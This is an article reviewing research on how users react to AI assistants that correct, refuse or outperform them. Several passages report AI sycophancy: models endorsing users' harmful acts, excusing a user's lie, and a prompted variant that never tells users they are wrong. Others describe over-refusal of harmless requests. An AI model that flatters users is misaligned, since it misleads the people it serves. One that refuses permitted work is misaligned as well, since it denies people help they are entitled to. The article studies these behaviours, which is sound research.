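# User preferences for AI that corrects, refuses or outperforms its users

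## The three behaviours and what counts as a preference

Research on user preferences for AI asks what people want from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and how they react to what they get. People generally want an assistant that is truthful, safe and capable. But these qualities can be unwelcome, because a truthful assistant will sometimes tell users they are wrong, a safe one will refuse some of their requests, and a capable one may do their work better than they can. Researchers have studied how people react to these behaviours using experiments, surveys and usage records. Their results often seem to conflict, partly because studies use one word for different behaviours and "preference" for several different measurements.

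Suppose a woman applying for a job as a warehouse supervisor pastes her draft letter and CV into an AI assistant and asks for help. The letter claims three years in charge of a stockroom, but the CV shows eighteen months, and the assistant points out the mismatch. She then asks it to add a forklift licence she does not hold, and it declines. Finally, she asks for a new version of the letter, and the assistant writes a better one than she could have.

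Pointing out the mismatch is a correction, in which the assistant tells a user that their claim, judgement or work is mistaken or flawed. Turning down the forklift licence request is a refusal, which means declining to do what the user asked because the system or its makers judge it harmful or improper. The better letter is an example of outperformance, where an AI does a task better than its user. The applicant may be grateful for the corrected dates and still resent the refusal, so evidence about one behaviour is a poor guide to preferences about the others.

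### What the behaviours get confused with

A reply counts as a correction because of its content, whatever its tone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem that the assistant would otherwise rate as bad. The assistant could correct the user politely, by saying that it is understandable to like the poem and then naming its flaws, or rudely, by saying that the poem is bad and the user is wrong to like it.

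The same researchers tested how much tone matters. They took replies to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Every reply said they were. A language model rewrote each reply to acknowledge the poster's side while keeping the verdict, and 200 participants rated both versions from 1 to 7. Rewriting raised the ratings of human comments by 1.50 points on average and those of AI replies by 0.13. Human comments on that forum are often harsh and AI replies generally are not, which probably explains most of the gap. The participants were also judging advice to a stranger, which is easier to accept than advice to oneself. Still, because tone alone can change ratings, researchers who compare a warm, agreeing assistant with a cold, disagreeing one cannot tell whether people disliked the correction or the tone.

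A reply is also a correction only if the user has made a mistake. If the applicant's dates had been right, querying them would have been contradiction for its own sake. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for an assistant that can "respectfully disagree" with users, but it lists as a violation a reply that lectures a user on the nation's failings when the user asks whether it is fine to celebrate Independence Day. Counterarguments on request also differ from corrections. A user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" has asked for opposition, and supplying it does not imply that the user is mistaken.

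Abstention is similar to refusal, but it means declining to answer because the system lacks the knowledge or confidence to answer correctly. If the applicant asks what the company pays its supervisors and the assistant replies that it does not know, it has abstained. It had no salary figure to give, whereas it could have typed "forklift licence". A technical failure, such as a reply that breaks off after two lines, involves no judgement about harm or knowledge. To the applicant, a curt "I can't help with that" could be any of the three.

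The research literature does not keep the terms apart either. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) measures satisfaction with replies of the kind in its title and calls them refusals. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, counts pointing out a problem in the user's question as abstention, although the person who asked has in effect received a correction. The research institute Ai2 offers a cleaner sorting. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) puts everything short of a direct answer under one heading and then divides it by cause:

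- A question with a false premise, such as when George Orwell wrote "Tom Sawyer", calls for correcting the premise.
- A question about events after the model's training data ends calls for admitting the limit.
- An unsafe request calls for a refusal.

Ai2 also describes over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one; its example is a question about how to "break into" the car detailing business. OpenAI has been moving towards similar divisions. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a separate section on being clear about capabilities and limits. It is therefore useful to check which replies participants saw in any study of "refusals".

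An assistant outperforms a user when it does a task better than that user would, not just faster. An assistant that takes ten seconds to write a letter the applicant could have written in an hour has saved her time but has not outperformed her. Establishing outperformance requires a standard other than her own impression, such as whether hiring managers prefer the assistant's letter when they don't know who wrote each one. Because the comparison is with this particular user, a letter that a professional writer would find dull may still be better than hers. A better product also does not always meet the request. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, notes in its published guidance for the model that someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed.

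Users' own verdicts on a model are a poor guide to how well they perform with it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), participants reported their attitude to a language model before and after working on tasks with it. Their performance had no detectable relation to the change in their acceptance of the model (a standardised coefficient of −0.01, where 0 means no relation). That change was much more closely related to whether the model had met their expectations.

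### Sycophancy, the failure to correct

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the case warrant. The assistant would be sycophantic if it had the applicant's CV and still replied that three years of experience make a strong opening. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces how the idea has broadened. It starts with a 2021 description by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra of people who will do anything to please you in the short term, regardless of the consequences. It then covers early observations that language models repeat back the answers a user favours, and later accounts that include softer kinds of affirmation.

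Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three necessary conditions for sycophancy. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves. The response must shift towards that cue, and the shift must reduce accuracy, scrutiny or appropriate correction. The applicant's proud "three years" is the cue, the compliment is the shift, and the failure to mention the CV is the loss. Praise for a good letter doesn't meet the last condition. Nor does a change of mind after she produces a contract that proves the three years, because the assistant is then responding to evidence. Under these conditions, silence can be sycophantic. The hard part, deciding what correction the case called for, still requires human judgement, and Li and colleagues have so far tested the conditions on only 48 items.

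*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can agree with a user without praising them, or praise a user while disagreeing with them. An assistant that calls an applicant a gifted writer and then corrects her dates may be flattering her, but it still counts as correcting her.

Courtesy raises scores on common tests of sycophancy. Isley and colleagues scored replies on four existing indicators, including validation, indirectness and positivity. When they rewrote human comments to be more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. A high score may therefore come from an assistant that gives in to the user or from one that disagrees politely, and a finding that people "like sycophancy" may partly reflect a liking for good manners.

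### Four things called a preference

Suppose three assistants answer the applicant's request. One praises her draft, one lists its errors, starting with the wrong dates, and one writes her a new letter. Which does she prefer?

A week earlier she wrote in a survey that an AI should tell her plainly what is wrong with her work. That is her stated preference, what people say they want when asked in general, and it favours the list of errors. Right after reading the replies, she rates the praise 6 out of 7, the new letter 5 and the list 4. But the deadline is midnight, so she sends the new letter, and the next month she pays for the assistant that wrote it. That is her revealed preference, what people pick when they choose between actual responses or products. At the interview, the manager asks about a sentence on stock reconciliation that she cannot explain. She now wishes she had sent her own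 letter with the dates corrected and only the weak last paragraph rewritten, which none of the three assistants had offered. This is her reflective preference, what people would want after seeing the consequences and thinking it over.

She was sincere throughout. The distinction between stated and revealed preference comes from economics and marketing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives the usual reason the two differ, which is that people lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers when they state a preference, but face constraints and trade-offs when they choose. Those constraints also limit what a choice shows about preference. She chose late at night from the options in front of her, and might have chosen differently if there had been a better one.

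*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests how well people's general statements predict their ratings. It uses data from late 2023, in which 1,396 people said how important various qualities of AI responses were to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 1 to 100. The study counted text features meant to stand for each quality, such as numbers and names for "factual and informative". On average, people who cared more about a quality did not reward those features noticeably more, but they did favour responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. The statements were therefore informative at the level of overall impressions. The survey had not asked about length, which had the strongest association with ratings of any feature. A response one standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) longer than its rivals scored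 5.56 points higher.

Chen and colleagues, like many researchers, call these ratings revealed preferences. It is safer to reserve that term for choices, because a rating takes little effort and commits the rater to nothing. The applicant gave her highest rating to a reply she never used. Choices can also be more informative than written instructions. In the experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI acting for them more accurately through example choices, and many did not recognise which method served them better.

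Reflective preferences are the hardest to observe. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied them with a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation with an assistant, then to rate it again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Of the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust ratings changed in 40 and fell in 32 of those. One participant had passed ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy on to colleagues with complete confidence, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Trust was the only one of five reported qualities to show a statistically significant change, and it barely met the threshold (p = 0.045). The study also had only eight participants, so its findings are only suggestive.

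*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a much larger scale that points the same way. It examined conversations that users of Claude had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had then acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent personal messages that Claude drafted, and later wrote to it that "it wasn't me". Users who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they had not found out. The study compares different conversations and does not track how one person's opinion changes, but its findings fit the applicant's case well, since both suggest that users feel regret only after they see a consequence.

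*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that in new situations people seldom have ready-made preferences and instead form them through reflection. If so, a researcher's questions help to form the answers. One of Gebreegziabher's participants said the repeated surveys had made them warier of flattering replies. Anthropic still relies on reflective preferences when it tells Claude to encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Claude then has to estimate a judgement that the person may never have made.

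### From ratings to training

Rating scales are one of three measures that recur in this research, and points on different scales are not directly comparable. The 1.50-point gain for politer wording in the Reddit experiment covers a quarter of the distance from 1 to 7, while the 5.56-point gain for length covers about 6 per cent of the distance from 1 to 100.

The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which people prefer a given response, regardless of how strongly they prefer it. If 100 applicants see the flattering reply beside the list of errors and 62 pick the flattering reply, its win rate is 62 per cent. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the applicants were evenly split.

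Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the individual ratings. If the flattering reply averages 5.2, the list averages 4.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the two sets of ratings overlap a lot. If both follow bell curves with that standard deviation, a random rating of the flattering reply is higher than a random rating of the list only about 64 per cent of the time.

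Developers also use such comparisons to train assistants. They collect people's choices between responses, use a formula to turn those choices into scores, and train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its responses higher. Developers now add other training material, but Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback still plays a central role and that most of the datasets capture short-term preferences. A judgement like the applicant's 6 for the flattering reply can shape what millions of other users read, but developers usually wouldn't record her second thoughts after the interview.

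## What people say they want when asked

A rating records what someone thinks of one reply. To learn what people want in general, researchers and pollsters ask them. People say they want AI to tell the truth and not to help with dangerous requests, and that they are uneasy about how fast it is advancing. These answers are harder to interpret alongside the questions than on their own.

### Truth and correction

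For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, between 22 November and 22 December 2023. They asked each participant to imagine "instructing an AI language model how to behave" and to write two to five sentences on the traits it should always show. Participants could also describe behaviour they did not want.

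Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mention. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49 per cent, followed by friendliness and care at 23 per cent and politeness at 22 per cent. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite the truthfulness result as evidence of what people want, and contrast it with their own participants, who found an accuracy-first assistant less satisfying than more agreeable ones. The 49 per cent figure comes from recoding older answers, given when many participants had barely used a chatbot. It is also approximate, because a second person who independently coded a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

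Asking for truthfulness also differs from asking for correction. Most participants who mentioned truthfulness used words like "factual" or "accurate", which describe the assistant's own statements. An assistant could meet that request without ever checking the user's statements. Among participants who said more, some asked for expert consensus or cited sources, some wanted all sides presented so that they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. Many asked the AI to admit when it doesn't know, which is a request for abstention.

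Another 18 per cent objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. Someone who wants the AI to "leave the decision to the human" might welcome it correcting a date but resent it correcting an opinion. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a participant who asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and thought the accurate replies were propaganda. Such a person can sincerely ask for a truthful AI and still reject its accurate answers.

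The PRISM answers have held up over time. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) showed 530 of the participants their old answers. By then 32 per cent used language models daily, up from 5 per cent, yet 92 per cent agreed that their old answer still represented their preferences. Nearly half edited it when invited to, mostly lightly. People have some reason to stand by their own words, so the 92 per cent probably overstates how stable the preferences were. Participants also gave higher ratings to conversations in which the assistant was more sycophantic.

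The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI around the world, asked about correction more directly. Its *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* draws on a "semi-representative" global sample of over 2,000 people, 77.4 per cent of whom agreed that AI systems should offer alternative viewpoints or corrective information when users discuss inaccurate topics. The question combines counterarguments with corrections, which people may value differently, and respondents could easily have taken "users" to mean other people. The result is compatible with another finding, that 37 per cent named "validation and understanding" as a main benefit of using AI, since people can want comfort about a bad week and accuracy about a tax rule.

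### Dangerous requests and who sets the limits

Large majorities of Americans would stop AI from helping with obviously dangerous things. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results*, 81 per cent said AI should not be allowed to give instructions for making weapons, 87 per cent said the same about making illegal drugs, and 88 per cent about instructing or encouraging self-harm.

The same poll also found that 73 per cent would bar AI from recommending how people should vote, and 62 per cent would bar it from giving definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans. These questions covered what AI should be allowed to do, not how a chatbot should respond. Someone who wants weapons instructions blocked may still prefer a partial answer to a flat refusal.

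When people write in their own words, safety comes up less often and divides them more. In the PRISM answers, 21 per cent asked for an AI that keeps people from harm, with instructions such as "Don't help terrorists". Only 11 per cent explicitly mentioned guardrails. Of those, 65 per cent were in favour, 23 per cent were against, and the rest had mixed feelings. Those against mentioned censorship and "watered down" answers. Some of those with mixed feelings had had their own fiction flagged, and many wanted warnings they could override. One participant had asked a model to play a transphobic parent so they could rehearse coming out, but the model refused.

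For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of a set of sensitive prompts, instead of asking them about rules. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Near-unanimity about drug recipes is therefore a poor guide to where people want the line on erotica. The 80 per cent figure may also overstate how closely the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. OpenAI adds that participants judged each reply without weighing trade-offs, so they could approve of erotica without considering children's safety.

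Two American polls from 2026 seem to contradict each other on who should set limits on AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, ran one of them on 25 February, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military use of Anthropic's models. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports that 53 per cent said companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent would require companies to give the military full access.

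Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June. When asked who should generally have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49 per cent chose the government, 16 per cent chose the companies and 35 per cent were unsure. Eighty per cent would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

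The two polls were conducted four months apart by different pollsters, but the difference in wording probably matters more. ITIF's question presented the company as the side restraining surveillance and weapons. With Verasight's question, respondents could easily picture a company rushing out something unsafe. Both results are consistent with a public that sides with whoever seems more cautious and has no settled view on whether companies or governments should set the limits.

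### AI that is better than people

People are more pessimistic about more capable AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16 per cent a positive one, while 31 per cent expected a negative effect on themselves. Majorities also thought AI is advancing too quickly, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In a March 2026 Ipsos poll cited by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 66 per cent of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down.

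Many people apparently expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own, a similar gap between self and society. Seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of surveys from several countries, reports that most people in North America and Europe do not expect AI to replace them personally in the next few years.

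These questions are about AI's effects and the speed of its development. Someone can answer all of them pessimistically and still want an assistant that writes a better letter than they can. They can also want the industry to slow down without wanting the chatbots they use now to be worse. Pew found that 38 per cent of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work.

People answer differently when a question compares AI with particular people. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 surveys, which covered more than 70 countries, 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. This may reflect a low opinion of local politicians, and the question measured what people believe AI could do, not what they want it to do. In the Project's *Democracy and AI*, only 28 per cent agreed that an AI should override established rules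 or authorities if it calculates a better outcome.

The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73 per cent of 2,122 US adults polled by Johns Hopkins University wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. Even those who viewed AI most positively wanted this. People seem more willing to accept that an AI is good at something than to let it make decisions.

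### How the question shapes the answer

PRISM offers an unusually clean test of wording, because the same participants answered in two formats. Besides writing freely, they marked how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Chen and colleagues give the averages on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Quality | Average importance when asked about it |
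| --- | --- |
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 |
| Safe, does not risk harm | 80.5 |
| Several viewpoints | 76.0 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 |
| Reflects my values or culture | 54.2 |

Participants rated creativity almost 70, yet only 9 per cent brought it up unprompted. They rated safety 80.5, while 21 per cent asked for protection from harm. Neither the ratings nor the open-ended answers show the true level of concern. It is easy to rate any good quality highly, and people writing freely leave out whatever they take for granted or don't think of in the moment. The ratings are also of little help when two qualities conflict. If a participant gives 90 to both helpfulness and safety, the scores don't show which they would put first when a request is risky.

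Some survey questions steer respondents towards an answer. For its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 American adults in September 2025 whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three per cent said yes. Perhaps as many would have said yes without the examples, but we can't tell from this question.

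For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke to Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. One question, as quoted in The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The wording invites people to wish for things AI could do, and makes it awkward to reply that they would rather do the job themselves. The 80,508 respondents already used Claude and were willing to be interviewed by an AI, so the size of the sample does not make them typical of the public.

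Headlines can distort answers further. *58% ChatGPT Users Want Bot To Argue Back With Answers*, a Firstpost item by Ham (2025), covers a survey by the company Joi AI. According to the item, the 58 per cent said that the chatbot's overly polite tone feels like customer service. Users can complain about tone without wanting more disagreement.

### Respectable answers and rules for other people

Saying that AI should be truthful also makes the speaker sound sensible, and a survey can't easily show how many people say it for that reason. People do seem to feel that some uses of AI are more respectable than others. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 11 per cent of Americans said they had submitted AI-produced work as their own, and 9 per cent had hidden from a partner or family member how much they use AI. People who hide it at home may also hide it from a pollster, so the real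 figures are probably higher. An anonymous form reduces the embarrassment, but respondents may still want to think well of themselves.

Sincere answers can also mislead if people have someone else in mind. The PRISM participants who rated safety at 80.5 then talked to models about topics of their choice, from recipes to abortion. Chen and colleagues found that they rated replies 2.14 points lower out of 100 for each standard deviation of extra refusal or disclaimer language. Few of them probably saw themselves as the people the safety rule was meant to stop.

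The Collective Intelligence Project asked people how an AI company should respond to a mental health crisis, either a friend's or their own. For a friend's crisis, 30.1 per cent of respondents wanted a human to review the friend's conversation with the AI and reach out. For their own, respondents preferred something less invasive. The largest group, 38.9 per cent, chose a simple referral to a hotline, and 12.9 per cent wanted the company to do nothing, for the sake of privacy. The published summary does not give the share who wanted human outreach in their own crisis, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

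Medical advice may work the same way. Most Americans in the YouGov poll would not allow AI to give a definitive diagnosis. But an American freelancer whom Anthropic interviewed credited Claude with leading to the right diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones.

People can sincerely want a rule for everyone and an exception for themselves. The applicant for the warehouse job could tell a pollster that AI must never invent qualifications, mean it, and still ask an AI to invent a forklift licence an hour later. People know their own intentions but can't check a stranger's, and some may want a rule because it would restrain them on a bad day. Several PRISM participants included the exception when they stated the rule, asking for an AI that avoids certain behaviour "unless expressly requested". A poll that asks what AI should be allowed to do doesn't let respondents add that condition.

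## Whether people prefer an AI that agrees or one that challenges them

More than three quarters of the people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey agreed that AI should offer alternative viewpoints or corrective information. In experiments, participants talk to assistants that differ in how readily they agree, then rate them or choose between them. They mostly favour an agreeable assistant over a critical one, but the strength of that preference depends heavily on whether the agreeable assistant is compared with an AI that disapproves of the user, one that takes no side, or an ordinary chatbot, which is already fairly agreeable.

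### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models, and counted how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They excluded replies that took no position.

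On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. The models also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of 2,000 prompts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, although the community had decided against the poster every time. The models endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

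The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, this figure covers the general and Reddit prompts. Cheng and colleagues had picked Reddit posts that the community condemned, so human endorsement of those posts was zero. Because a ratio to zero is undefined, the 49 per cent is presumably an average gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase.

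The same researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit, where the community had blamed the poster each time. They read a reply that either defended or faulted them, and wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with an assistant over eight rounds of live chat. The assistant either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The endorsing version affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

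The table shows how much difference the agreeable reply made, in points on a scale from 1 to 7. One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied how warm and human-like the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
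| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants liked the agreeable assistant moderately more, rating it about half a point higher on most measures in the live chat. The agreeable assistant had a larger effect on how they saw the conflict. Those who had discussed a real quarrel with it were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or try to put things right. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75 per cent of those written after a critical reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared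 with 50 per cent after an agreeable one.

A warmer style had no detectable effect on either judgement. People rated the reply higher when they believed a human had written it, and their trust in the adviser's integrity rose by 1.09 points, more than it did with agreement. But the agreeable reply swayed people just as much when they thought an AI had written it, leaving them equally sure of themselves even though they trusted the AI less.

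Each participant met only one assistant, so "preferred" here means that one group gave higher ratings than another. The assistant that didn't agree with users was openly disapproving. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version to compare, because people often took "neutral" replies as mild approval, so their experiments can't separate a liking for agreement from a dislike of criticism. It is also unclear who had been at fault in the live chats. Some participants may have done nothing wrong and had good reason to give a low rating to an assistant that told them otherwise.

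### Support from a chatbot and from friends

Another team tried to supply the missing neutral assistant. GPT-4o drafted a reply without being told to take a side, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. The team registered its main analyses in advance and used the assistant in five studies with 3,075 participants in the United States between January and April 2026.

The first study asked participants to rate how important comfort, reassurance about their worth, information, and feeling certain were in a conversation about a personal problem. Half answered with a person close to them in mind and half with a chatbot in mind. People typically look to friends and family for comfort and reassurance. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, and the sycophantic one provided both comfort and reassurance within a single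 conversation.

In the third study, 592 people first named the person they would normally go to for advice. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, because the assistant had made being understood seem easy.

The fourth study followed 1,400 adults for three weeks. The team assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about situations such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The team chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that easy approval might do some harm.

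By the end of the three weeks, participants with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Their satisfaction with real social interactions was slightly lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 (d = 0.20), but they did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. The study was too short to tell whether the drop would grow or fade.

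Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found in people's willingness to apologise may have come from the critical assistant making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than a conversation with a neutral one. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic group felt more certain of their views than the challenged group, but not detectably more certain than the neutral group. This explanation remains a conjecture, since blaming someone less is not the same as apologising to them.

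### Choosing between three assistants

In the fifth study, 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it with all three assistants, for three turns each. The assistants appeared in random order as Models A, B and C, with no hint of how they differed. Participants then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to.

Of the 500 people, 273 (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected from an even split. The other 227 divided fairly evenly between the neutral and challenging assistants. The team's chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the votes depart from an even three-way split, is consistent with 125 votes for one and 102 for the other (25.0 and 20.4 per cent), but it doesn't show which came second. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a detectable difference.

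People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than either of the other groups to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that it was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Those who chose the neutral assistant differed from the majority mainly in saying less often that their assistant understood them best. The three groups did not differ detectably in how often they said that their assistant gave the most useful advice.

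So the majority enjoyed talking to the sycophantic assistant more, and the question invited them to choose on that basis. They had not concluded that it gave better advice. Someone might happily keep talking to one assistant about a difficult sister but want another to check a job application. The majority's choice is a revealed preference for how a conversation feels, formed within a few minutes and before anyone had acted on the advice.

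### When agreement looks objective

Stanford reports that participants in the conflict experiments rated the sycophantic and critical assistants as objective at the same rate. Part of the reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. In one test, a user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model excused the lie in language that sounds like analysis, replying that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

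*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an even more lopsided pattern in three other experiments, where participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who believe their own view is correct will see an assistant that shares it as fair. Someone who asks for a truthful AI may therefore rate a flattering one very highly and believe it is truthful.

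In the choice experiment, by contrast, many people who picked the challenging assistant gave objectivity as their reason. They had just talked to all three assistants, which probably made the sycophantic one's slant easier to notice. Most AI users are like the participants who met only one assistant and had nothing to compare it to.

### An assistant that puts accuracy first

Naveed and Fain compared a baseline version of GPT-5.4-mini, which had no added instructions, with three variants. They created the variants with system prompts, which are standing instructions that the user does not see. They instructed the "objective" variant to judge claims on their merits, point out flawed assumptions even when not asked, and hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" variant was to affirm first and raise concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" variant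 was never to tell users they were wrong.

The prompts had the intended effect in benchmark tests. In one, each version answered questions, and a simulated user then repeatedly pushed back in favour of a wrong answer. The objective version ended with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6 per cent, the soft-sycophantic version with 44.7 per cent and the hard-sycophantic version with 8.7 per cent. Without such pressure, all four scored between 53 and 55 per cent on a separate test of general knowledge, so the sycophantic versions' lower scores in the first test came from giving way to the user.

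Two hundred people then used one of the four versions to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated each conversation on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for treating their viewpoint respectfully, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It also scored lower than the baseline on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). The baseline did not differ detectably from either sycophantic version on any of these measures.

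Roughly 37 per cent of discussions changed people's opinions, with little difference between the two versions. The objective version seemed to make more people less confident. Confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of its discussions, compared with 3.6 per cent for the baseline, but the overall difference between the versions fell just short of significance once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Some users may dislike an assistant because it makes them doubt something. It is hard to say whether the doubt did these users any good, since the proposals have no agreed right answer.

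This also limits what we can infer about the ratings from the accuracy scores. Participants argued about policy with an assistant whose instructions made it accurate on other questions, and they never had to choose between a true answer and a false one. By the definitions used here, the assistant was challenging participants more than correcting them. Its prompt also included instructions to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so its tone may partly explain its lower ratings.

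In a second experiment, another 198 participants wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions, which could comment on the drafts but not rewrite them. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without information about which version had given the feedback. Scores rose by 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the baseline, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic version and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one. The final scores did not differ detectably between versions after adjusting for the quality of the first drafts.

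The objective version prompted people to add nearly 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for the soft-sycophantic version. But the emails were short and simple, and 64 per cent of the writers rated their English as advanced, so there was little for tougher criticism to fix. A longer or harder writing task would be a fairer test of the value of such criticism.

### How the baseline changes the result

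In the choice experiment, people clearly preferred a sycophantic assistant to a neutral one. Naveed and Fain found that people rated an objective assistant lower but did not rate a flattering one above the baseline. These results don't conflict, because "neutral" and "baseline" mean different things.

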